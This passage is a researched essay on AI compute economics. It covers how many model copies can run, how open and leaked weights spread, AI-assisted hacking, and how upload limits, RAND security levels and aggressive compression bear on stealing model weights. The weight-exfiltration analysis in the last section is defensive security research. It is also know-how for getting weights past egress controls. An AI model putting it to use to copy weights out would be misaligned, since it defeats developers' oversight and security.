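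A developer also doesn't have to use the extra reasoning on every task. As Ord points out, it might use 1,000 times more compute on a hard mathematics problem than on an easy question, whereas a larger model uses more compute on every question. If 1 percent of tasks take 1,000 times the usual compute and the rest take the usual amount, the average task takes about 11 times the usual compute, and the hard 1 percent accounts for about 91 percent of the total. The number of copies that can run then depends mostly on how many hard tasks people give them.

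Ord also argues that if human-level AI came from larger training runs alone, it might well cost much less than human labour from the start. Its owner could spend the profits on more chips, run more copies and earn more. If reaching human level also took more inference compute, each further tenfold increase could raise the cost of using the AI up to tenfold, so the first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. Safety researchers could then study them, and officials could see them demonstrated, before they changed the economy. Ord concedes that "human-level" is a loose term for systems far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, and suggests comparing costs one job at a time.

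Such a period would be short if prices kept falling at their recent rate, though the delay would still be useful to anyone trying to prepare. The price of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. At that rate, an AI that initially cost ten times a human wage would match it in about 11 months, and a $3,000 task would cost $3 in under three years.

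### Training the next model on the reasoning

Another reply to the January post argued that it had misjudged the purpose of expensive reasoning, and that much of the point of a model like o1 is to produce training data. When the model finds the right answer to a hard problem, the developer can cut the dead ends out of its reasoning and train the next model on the clean solution. The next model reaches answers more directly, and the developer can distil it into a small model that is cheap to run. The developer does the long search once, during training, so the copies don't have to repeat it.

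Ord also considers this possibility. He cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data generated by many runs of o1. The method works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. A developer can also repeat the cycle of letting a model reason at length and then training a new model to give the same answers without the reasoning, starting each round with the newest model.

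The neural network in DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero can pick a move without search, but it plays much better when a search procedure runs it thousands of times per move. DeepMind had the network play 25,000 games against itself with search, trained it to predict the moves the search had chosen, and repeated the process. After 29 million games, or some 1,160 rounds by Ord's count, the program with search had an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network was still rated 3,055, about the level of a professional.

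Both sides can cite these numbers. DeepMind's network could play at a professional level with a single pass, which takes thousands of times less compute than searching. But search still added more than 2,100 points, so the best play continued to require much more compute. If language models behave the same way, human-level copies might come to need little compute while the most capable system at any time still needs a lot per task. That would favour the reply in a forecast about human-level AI, but it would give less support to arguments that require the copies to be at the frontier.

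However, most work lacks the clear rules and definite winner that Go has. Ord warns that for language models the process might soon level off, need a larger model at each step, or succeed only in fields such as mathematics. As of October 2025, he had not seen a lab use the full cycle successfully on a language model.

Using more compute for training also raises the number of copies a developer can run with that compute afterwards. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on its Grok 4 model as for the main training run on text. If the main run takes 6ND, the total is 12ND, and the same compute can run the finished model on 6D tokens instead of 3D. If longer reasoning means each task takes k times as many tokens, the model can do 6D/k worth of work, which is more than 3D if k is below 2. Ord thinks Grok 4 gained little ability for so much compute, though he calls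 the evidence inconclusive.

### Longer reasoning or longer tasks

In January 2026, Wiblin argued that more than half of AI progress during 2025 might have come from letting models compute longer on each question. If so, AI was on course to cost more than human labour. By July he had largely changed his mind. Models were writing chains of thought hundreds or thousands of times longer than several years earlier, but mainly because people were giving them much bigger tasks, which would also take a person longer and cost more in wages. In the formula, most of the extra tokens were used for additional work, so k had risen far less than the length of the chains.

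Wiblin relied on an analysis of METR data by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's main measure of AI models is the time horizon, the length of task (in a human professional's working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. Redwood took the tasks each model had completed near its own horizon and compared the price of the tokens with the cost of paying a person to do the same work. The tokens cost about 3 percent as much, and this ratio did not trend upward as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Horizons doubled roughly every three months, whether Redwood counted all successes or only those that cost less than 1/32 of a person's pay.

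A previous analysis of METR's data suggested that the hourly cost of the best systems was rising exponentially. It divided the budget per task that a model needed to reach its best horizon by the length of that horizon. But successes on much longer tasks help raise the measured horizon, so the budget has to cover those tasks too. GPT-5 needed a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, while the tasks of that length that it completed had a median cost of $1.29. Redwood's method seems better for deciding whether a company could afford to use the model on such tasks.

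This analysis also has weaknesses. Models may succeed mostly on tasks that happen to be cheap for them. Including failed attempts raised the cost for early reasoning models such as o1, which ran up high costs on tasks they never finished, though it didn't produce an upward trend. METR's tasks are cleanly specified problems in software, machine learning and computer security, which is probably the kind of work AI does best. Wiblin himself calls the result one analysis of one benchmark.

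Epoch AI had reached similar costs in 2025. It estimated that GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a programming task that takes a person an hour, which would cost $1 to $10 at list prices, compared with $50 to $100 in pay for the person. At 2,000 working hours a year, doing the work of 300 million people would cost between $0.6 trillion and $6 trillion a year. At o3's highest prices, one week of the same work would have cost more than that.

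These figures are also the prices customers pay, while a developer that runs copies for its own use pays only the cost of computing. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models rose from 38 percent to over 70 percent in the year to May 2026. At a 70 percent margin, work priced at 3 percent of a person's pay costs the developer about 1 percent of that pay.

Wiblin also infers from the 3 percent figure that a company could let an AI think 30 times as long as usual about something important and still pay no more than it would for a person. The gain would come only once and would cut the number of tasks the same chips could handle by a factor of 30. It might not be large, because thinking longer brings diminishing returns. METR's rule of thumb is that a model with a 50 percent success rate on a set of tasks always succeeds on a third of them, sometimes succeeds on another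 third and never succeeds on the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes.

One premise of the argument for fewer copies is also weaker now. In Ord's scenario, the ability gained in training would stay near GPT-5's level or rise slowly, so most progress would come from longer reasoning. But Wiblin estimates that Anthropic's Mythos model was three months ahead of the trend, and he credits a new main training run for the jump. So developers were still getting large improvements without relying on longer reasoning alone. Wiblin now expects the cost of inference scaling won't significantly constrain AI for at least the next few years.

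### Counting AI workers in 2025 and 2026

Forecasters had long expected millions of copies of leading models to run, and *Counting AGIs* quotes two examples. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy spoke of 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. The compute-optimal formula gives the same tenfold increase if each generation uses a hundred times as much training compute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, expected perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents" once human-level AI arrived. Neither quotation accounts for longer reasoning.

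In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run with GPT-5, counting only tasks that the model could already do. OpenAI's chips for running models could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token, that is enough for between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate from ChatGPT's traffic gave about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion.

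To convert tokens into workers, Epoch AI first assumed that people think at about 380 words per minute. An eight-hour day then comes to about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's output equal to the thinking of 80 million people. But GPT-5 gets less done per token than a person does. On METR's tasks it needs 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a day's work, so k, measured against human thinking, is between about 3 and 33. This lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median of 7 million, with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to around 300 million.

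The older, brain-based method assumes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each worker, so the same chips could run only about 100,000 workers. (Epoch AI describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but the ratio of the two figures is about 70.) For the tasks GPT-5 can do, it evidently needs much less compute than Cotra's central estimate for a brain, but this doesn't show how much compute an AI would need for the tasks GPT-5 can't do.

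The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent AI on 6 percent of its compute. Each copy would think at 50 times human speed and produce 500 words per second. Together they would produce some 670 million tokens per second, about 29 times Finnveden's lower bound for a quarter of the world's chips. The forecast depends on specialised chips for running models and on large gains in the models' efficiency.

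*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, October 2026) estimated how many agents could run at once on all the AI hardware that manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model such as those behind Claude Code. Li and Bye used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production, to calculate how many of Nvidia's GB300 chips could be supplied, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once.

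| Estimate | Hardware | Number running at once | What each one represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | 7 million | A person's working day |
| AI 2027 | 6 percent of one leading company's compute at the end of 2027 | 1 million | An AI at 50 times human thinking speed |
| Li and Bye, leading models | AI hardware produced worldwide, 2025–2027 | 33–171 million | A session that never stops |
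| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | The same | 1.9 billion | A session that never stops |

Li and Bye equate the 33 million to 171 million sessions with the weekly hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees, because the agents work nights and weekends. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. But an agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, because agents work faster and the quality of their work varies. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it sets for employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

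Nobody will use all this hardware for copies of a single model, either. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. With that share of the new hardware, the three companies could together run about 7 million to 51 million agents if they stopped training and experimenting. Karnofsky imagined several hundred million copies on one developer's computers around 2036. The 2026 figures are lower, but they are for hardware due nine years earlier.

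The choice of model affects how many agents can run more than most of the other assumptions do. The same hardware could run between 11 and 58 times as many agents on DeepSeek's efficient model as on the leading models. If copies had to reason much longer, a developer could offset part of the extra computation by moving routine work to a smaller model.

### Hardware for running agents

Counts based on FLOP also miss part of the improvement in chips. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Jason Li compared growth in the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents with growth in their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic. Capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold and arithmetic capacity 2.6-fold, so each unit of arithmetic capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

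Agents on long tasks build up long contexts, and the cost of reading those contexts depends on memory. Faster memory and faster links between chips can therefore help more than faster arithmetic. Epoch AI built an index that accounts for all three. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that gains in inference can be much larger than gains in raw speed.

If hardware capacity grew 4.6-fold a year, it alone would make up for a hundredfold rise in compute per task in about three years. At 2.6-fold a year, it would take nearly five. Ord's 1 percent would then apply to a model's first months, until new chips and models that need less compute brought the number of copies back up. But one year of growth is weak evidence for a trend, and part of the 4.6-fold increase came from buying more chips, which takes money and factories.

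Demand may also grow faster than the supply of hardware. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* warned in May 2026 of a likely shortage of computing power, especially for the long contexts that agents need, which would raise prices for the best models and push ordinary users to smaller ones. The rent for an H100, a chip from 2022, had already risen by half since December, according to Wiblin. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month, whereas the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports. A developer with a new model in 2026 would already be using its chips, so to run millions of copies it would have to take them from paying customers or its own researchers.

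### What difficult tasks cost in 2026

The price of a single piece of work now varies enormously. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, that effectively halves its key strength. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing at usage prices. The same amount would pay an engineer earning $50 to $100 an hour for six months to a year. The attack may have been worth the price, since HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but at nearly $1,700 an hour nobody could afford to run millions of copies this way.

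Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated company network, with the model's safeguards off and no active defenders. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reports that the model compromised the network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. The HAWK attack cost about as much as 600 such runs.

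## How cheaper models spread through publication and leaks

Anyone can download GLM 5.3, the model that built working attacks on Firefox. Forecasts of AI copies mostly concern the developer's own computers, but other people can also run a model on theirs. They must either train a capable model or obtain someone else's weights, and they need the hardware and skill to run it. DeepMind's 2022 result made training somewhat cheaper and running much cheaper. It also made the weight files smaller, but it gave developers no reason to publish them.

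### What the new rule saved

GPT-3 makes a convenient example, because Ben Cottier studied how models like it spread, in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He used DeepMind's formula to find the cheapest way to match GPT-3's loss. Epoch AI's corrected coefficients give a less dramatic answer:

| | GPT-3 | Same loss, original formula | Same loss, corrected formula |
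|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 15 billion | 41 billion |
| Training tokens | 0.3 trillion | 1.17 trillion | 0.78 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.2 × 10²³ | 1.05 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| Running cost per token (FLOP) | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 0.3 × 10¹¹ | 0.8 × 10¹¹ |
| File size at two bytes per parameter | 350 GB | 30 GB | 82 GB |

By the corrected formula, the training compute falls by a factor of only 1.6, much less than the saving on each token.

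The smaller model needs 2.6 times as much text, and large firms have the most text. Cottier estimated that collecting GPT-3's raw text would cost about $660,000. If that cost grows in proportion, the extra text adds about $1 million. He also estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, of which the cut in compute would have saved nearly $5 million. By 2022, with cheaper chips, the same cut would have saved only about $700,000, so the extra text might have cancelled the saving for a newcomer who had to collect everything from scratch.

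But one group can collect a dataset and publish it for everyone, and 0.78 trillion tokens is well below the 3.2 trillion that nostalgebraist estimated were on the public internet. Text is scarcer for developers trying to build the world's best model, and this is where Nardo expected the owners of private text to gain. Needing so much text helps large firms stay ahead, but it does little to stop others from matching an older model and doesn't affect people who download a finished one.

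### From GPT-3 to a model anyone could download

Cottier examined nine models, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which required at least 10²³ FLOP of training compute and a design that uses every parameter for every token.

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication, but kept it inside the company. In May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI published GPT-3, Meta released a deliberate replica called OPT-175B to researchers who applied for access. Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people would qualify. That July BigScience, an open research collaboration, published BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that anyone with 329 gigabytes of storage could download. Cottier judged both models to be about two percentage points less accurate than GPT-3 on average, so they only roughly matched it.

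| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Compute cost including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals. DeepMind's rule can't explain the fall in cost, because DeepMind published it only two months before OPT-175B came out. Meta trained on Nvidia's A100 chips, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100s that OpenAI had used. It also benefited from free software for training large models.

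Training was still out of reach for most groups. Cottier was 85 percent confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model had come from a company with more than $10 million, sometimes working with a university or a state. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 and reached 20 billion parameters, using computing donated by a cloud company. Training that model took about 9 × 10²² FLOP, roughly half of what the corrected formula requires to match GPT-3, so DeepMind's rule brought such a group close to its goal.

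Cottier expected about 100 more organisations to train a GPT-3-like model by August 2024 if money were the only obstacle, and about 20 once he accounted for the shortage of expertise. Both estimates assume a threefold reduction in compute, so the corrected coefficients would lower them.

Running one of these models cost far less. A server with eight A100s rented for about $10 an hour, and BLOOM could generate 150 million words on it in a day for $240. The same number of words from GPT-3 cost $4,000 at OpenAI's prices. A model with 41 billion parameters instead of BLOOM's 176 billion would have generated them for under $60. Cottier guessed that 5,000 people had the skills to run BLOOM themselves, with a range of 100 to 45,000. When a reader asked why it should take much expertise, he replied that he might have underestimated how straightforward it was.

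He also estimated the cost of using such a model on a scale large enough to matter. Generating as much text as 1 percent of a year's tweets would cost $160,000 in computing, and helping a million programmers for a year would cost $2 million. He estimated that the largest worthwhile use would cost $2.6 million, about a fifth of the cost of developing the model.

In February 2023 Cottier corrected this part of the study. Facebook had reported that running models took up 70 percent of its AI hardware's power capacity, and Google had reported that it used about 60 percent of its machine learning energy. Cottier now believed that running the most successful language models took much more compute in total than developing them.

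He still advised anyone who wants to limit the spread of AI to focus on training. A developer has to pay for a whole training run before it has a usable model, whereas a user can start with one server and add more later. This seems right for a propaganda campaign or a gang of hackers, since neither needs to run a model at anything like ChatGPT's volume. The correction matters more to a company that hopes to compete with OpenAI for customers.

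### The LLaMA leak

In the same week, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models kept small so they would be cheap to run. Meta again gave the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them.

| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits per parameter | Memory at 4 bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
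| 13 billion | 26 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 33 billion | 66 GB | 17 GB |
| 65 billion | 130 GB | 33 GB |
| 175 billion (GPT-3, for comparison) | 350 GB | 88 GB |

The largest LLaMA was almost the same size as Chinchilla and was trained on the same amount of text, 1.4 trillion tokens, so the leak gave the public a rough equivalent of a model that DeepMind had never released. Meta reported that even the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests. DeepMind's formula predicts a higher loss for that version than for GPT-3, so better training text and other improvements presumably made up the difference. As recently as November 2022, Cottier had been 90 percent confident that nobody could immediately download a model clearly better than GPT-3.

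On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that stored the parameters in 4 bits each and ran the smallest LLaMA on a MacBook. A laptop that reads 100 gigabytes per second from memory can read the model's 3.5 gigabytes of parameters in 35 milliseconds, which allows up to 29 tokens per second, faster than most people read. With only one user the arithmetic units are mostly idle, but this matters little on a personal laptop. A model of GPT-3's size would generate about one token per second on the same laptop, if the laptop had enough memory.

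Three days later, researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, which they made by training the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions. They had paid OpenAI less than $500 to generate 52,000 training examples with one of its models, and spent less than $100 on computing for the training. Within weeks, hobbyists were running versions of LLaMA on phones and on the Raspberry Pi, a tiny, cheap computer.

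The blogger Simon Willison compared the leak to the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that users had quickly adapted in hundreds of ways. In an internal memo that leaked in May, a Google researcher argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over people working with open models. In June two US senators wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risk of misuse before the release.

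The memo overstated how much the hobbyists had achieved. In tests that spring, Berkeley researchers found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but gained little of its factual accuracy. For a few hundred dollars, fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) could make a capable model easier to use, but most of the capability of the hobbyists' models came from Meta's original training run.

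### Why the richest developers get new capabilities first

Later that year Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of how capabilities spread when training gets cheaper. A developer invests i dollars, which buy an amount of computation that depends on hardware prices. That computation gives a level of performance that depends on the quality of the training methods. Combining the two steps gives

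p = f(i),

where f rises over time as chips and methods improve. They draw it as a curve with investment along the bottom and performance up the side. Progress shifts the curve to the left, so more people can afford any given level of performance. This is the access effect. Progress also shifts the curve upward, so everyone gets more performance for the same money, including the developers who spend the most. This is the performance effect.

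Suppose one developer spends 100 times as much as another, and training becomes ten times more efficient. The smaller developer can now build what used to take ten times its budget. But the larger one gets the same tenfold gain, so it still reaches new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

How long the smaller developer takes to catch up with a given capability depends on the rate of progress. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition halves every nine months. Together these make training about 3.6 times cheaper each year. At that rate, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget reaches the same capability about three and a half years after the leader, and one with a tenth of the budget reaches it a little under two years after.

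In this model, DeepMind's rule is a single jump in f. It cut the compute anyone needed to match GPT-3 by a factor of 1.6, but it also halved the compute DeepMind needed to match Gopher, so it did little to level the field.

Smaller developers can catch up with the leader if better performance stops mattering beyond some point. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing by spending more. The same might be true of a dangerous capability. Once a model can find the ordinary weaknesses in a company's network, a better model is of little extra use to an attacker who only wants to get in.

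Pilz and colleagues argue that governments should prepare defences after a dangerous capability is discovered and before it spreads. Leading developers could help by using their stronger models, for instance to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues doubt this would work in every field. In biology, a very capable model might still fail to find a cure for a disease that a weaker one had helped to design.

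In the basic model, people can use only what they have trained themselves. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone else can skip the cost of training, and nobody can take the files back. Pilz and colleagues treat this as an exception, citing Llama 2, which Meta published for research and commercial use in July 2023, but it looks more like the normal route. Cottier found nine GPT-3-like models trained before OPT-175B, and none of them had widely available weights. Most people who got such a model got it because a few well-funded organisations decided to publish one. The delay for everyone else therefore depends less on their own budgets than on how far the leading developer is ahead of the most advanced large developer willing to publish its weights.

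### How far open models trail in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because of its skill at hacking. By September, the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, which makes the GLM series, could build complete software exploits on its own at a comparable level. This comparison came from an American AI developer, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports it in a joint investigation with the House committee on China. The committees conclude that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity.

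The gap was about five months for this one ability, compared with 23 months for GPT-3. It could easily be longer for other abilities, and the committees were arguing for government action. Still, the US standards agency NIST also judged Zhipu's model to be the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. The committees add that anyone can remove such a model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in compute.

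Five months is surprisingly short given the figures in Pilz's model. If training gets 3.6 times cheaper a year, five months makes up for only a 1.7-fold difference in spending. Those figures are older estimates for images, and methods for training language models may be improving faster. Chinese developers may also have avoided much of the work by learning from American models. US investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect those models' outputs and replicate their abilities. This is distillation without the owner's consent, and it resembles what Stanford did on a tiny scale with Alpaca.

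American companies have adopted the Chinese models on a large scale. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) describes the models as cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. According to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026), both companies said they had paid the developers nothing, which leaves them only the cost of running the models.

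The House chairmen compare this to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to remove. They want an American programme of open-weight models, and they would bar Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a model on an American server doesn't need to send data to China, and the committees agree that running it there greatly reduces that risk. But replacing a model can be slow. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one it had built into a larger system.

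The supply of new open models could also shrink. Some recent Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Companies could keep running the models they have already downloaded, but these would gradually fall behind newer ones.

### Attackers with cheap models

Criminals have the same access to cheap open models as companies such as Airbnb. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Attackers were combining software that security testers use to automate break-ins with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to closed models. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also quotes an analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike, who said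 that many groups do well enough with older models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in. Within 90 minutes the model had found and exploited a common kind of database flaw.

This is roughly what the access effect predicts. The attackers aren't using the best models, and they don't need to. The centre found no new weaknesses in the attacks and said good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. It also said the tools gave attackers no capability they couldn't already get (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). But the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper.

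The reports don't say how many attackers used open models and how many bought illegal access to closed ones. If open weights disappeared, some attackers who used them would presumably buy illegal access instead. A company that runs a closed model can at least watch for abuse and cut off accounts, but nobody can do this when attackers run a downloaded model themselves.

### When a good answer needs a lot of computation

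The best open models no longer fit on a laptop. DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs at least ten H100s, which would cost about $960 a day at $4 per chip-hour, and long reasoning makes each task cost more. Ord argues that open weights therefore matter less than they used to. If a model needs a lot of computation to give good answers, someone who downloads it for free still has to pay for that computation. Such a model is less useful to honest users than an equally capable one that answers directly, and also less worrying as a source of misuse.

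At Airbnb's volume of 80,000 exchanges a day, an assistant that needed a dollar's worth of reasoning for each one would cost $29 million a year, and getting the weights for free would save comparatively little. But Ord's argument depends on reasoning being expensive. In the tests that Redwood Research analysed, the tokens cost only about 3 percent as much as human labour, and routine customer service needs far less reasoning than those tasks did.

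Ord makes an exception for people who need excellent results on only a few tasks, such as working out how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. They can afford to let a model reason for a very long time. The extra computation raises the danger because it lets weaker models reach the level these people need. The Firefox attacks, at about $1,000 each, fit this exception. That is far too much to spend on a customer-service reply, but a modest price for a working attack on a browser that millions of people use.

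## Whether smaller models are easier to steal

The most capable AI models of 2026 aren't open, so anyone who wants to run one outside its developer's control has to steal the weights. The danger depends on how hard the weights are to steal and on how much a thief could do with them. DeepMind's 2022 result affects both, because it made the best model for a given training budget smaller and cheaper to run.

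Few people seem to have connected smaller models with easier theft at the time. Researchers were already worried about theft in 2022, when Ladish and Heim argued in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* that people concerned with the long-term future should give security more priority. But Nardo's eight revisions to AI forecasts, from September of that year, don't include theft. RAND observed in a 2024 report on protecting weights that the large size of leading models makes theft easier to monitor or prevent.

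The earliest clear statement that smaller models are easier to steal seems to be in Ryan Kidd's January 2025 forum post, which applied o3's prices to Karnofsky's scenario. Kidd argued that small models that are expensive to run are easier to steal but harder to use, unless the thief is very rich. He was writing about reasoning models, not DeepMind's rule.

### The size of the file

At two bytes per parameter, Gopher's weights take up 560 gigabytes and Chinchilla's take up 140. If nothing restricts outbound data, a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second can move Gopher's weights in seven and a half minutes and Chinchilla's in just under two, so stealing the smaller model saves a thief a few minutes. Either model would fit on a portable drive.

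The two rules for choosing a model's size diverge further at larger compute budgets. At 10²⁶ FLOP, Kaplan's rule, as Nardo states it, gives about 22 trillion parameters, or a 45-terabyte file. DeepMind's rule gives 0.9 trillion, or 1.8 terabytes. Kaplan and colleagues expected their rule to fail at around a trillion parameters, so a 45-terabyte file was never likely, but DeepMind's rule removed a reason to expect files that large.

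A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, but a thief needs to copy all of them. Such a model can therefore be cheaper to run than a smaller model but harder to steal, because its file is larger. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open model, needs less computation per token than Chinchilla, but its 800-gigabyte file is nearly six times as large.

### Limits on outgoing data

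Most secrets, such as a password or a few thousand emails, are small enough to leave a company's network without noticeably adding to its traffic. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes using the unusually large size of model weights to protect them. A developer could cap the total data leaving the servers that hold the weights, perhaps tightly enough that an intruder with full control of those servers still couldn't copy the weights out.

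With a cap, the theft takes at least as long as the file's size divided by the permitted rate, and the defender has all that time to notice. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use a simple model in which the defender has a fixed chance p of discovering the theft each day. The chance that a theft lasting T days succeeds is

(1 − p)^T.

A file four times as large takes four times as long to steal, so the thief's chance of success is the chance for the smaller file raised to the fourth power. A thief with a 95 percent chance of stealing the small file has an 81 percent chance of stealing the large one, while a 50 percent chance falls to 6 percent. Size therefore matters most when the defender's limits are already strict. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a thief who moves data faster may also be easier to detect, but the model leaves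 this out.

RAND describes five levels of security, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. At level 4, which should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups, RAND suggests using hardware to limit the data leaving a protected site each year to a small portion of the weights' size, for example 5 percent. At that rate, copying out all the weights would take 20 years for either Gopher or Chinchilla. The smaller model is just as safe under this rule, but its developer can send less data out of the site each year.

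Level 5 concerns the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. One option at this level is to keep the weights on an isolated network from which no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave, apart from a special arrangement for models in public use. Because this cap is a fixed amount, a smaller file does leave faster:

| Model | File size | 5 percent of the file | Time to move the file at 50 GB a month |
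|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 2 bytes per parameter | 140 GB | 7 GB | 3 months |
| Gopher, 2 bytes per parameter | 560 GB | 28 GB | 11 months |
| GPT-4 at its leaked size, 2 bytes per parameter | 3,600 GB | 180 GB | 6 years |
| Nesov's 10-trillion-parameter model for 2026, half a byte per parameter | 5,000 GB | 250 GB | 8 years |

A popular service would struggle to operate under the yearly cap. OpenAI once produced 100 billion tokens a day, which at about 4 bytes per token comes to 400 gigabytes, nearly three times the size of Chinchilla's file. Redwood's proposal includes compressing the outputs, according to Brown and colleagues. A small public language model might compress the text to 3 bits per token, or about 38 gigabytes a day. For a model of GPT-4's size, the 5 percent cap would let each protected site send out half a gigabyte a day, so the developer would need about 75 sites. For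 Chinchilla, it would need about 2,000.

RAND allows several protected sites, each with its own copy of the weights. But every additional site must be guarded, and one of RAND's most urgent recommendations is to keep all copies on a limited number of systems. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and said they needn't hinder legitimate use much, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

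Images and video make a strict cap even harder. Brown and colleagues estimate that a user who reads ten pages of generated text a day receives 30 kilobytes, and that an image and half an hour each of voice and video would bring the total to about 1.2 gigabytes. They suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce the other media, so that the servers holding its weights need to send out only text.

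Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. They are among more than 100 security controls, most of which are common at other security-conscious companies. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as preliminary and experimental. The company expects to tighten them until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed. It also says it may eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

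### How far a thief could compress the weights

Someone stealing a model doesn't need the file in a form that runs efficiently. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, about a fourteenth of the usual 16 bits (they round this to sixteenfold compression). After further training to repair the damage, it scored 54.9 percent on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 56.5 for the original. If the same were possible for a leading model, compression would shrink the file a thief has to copy by much more than the fourfold difference in size between Gopher and Chinchilla.

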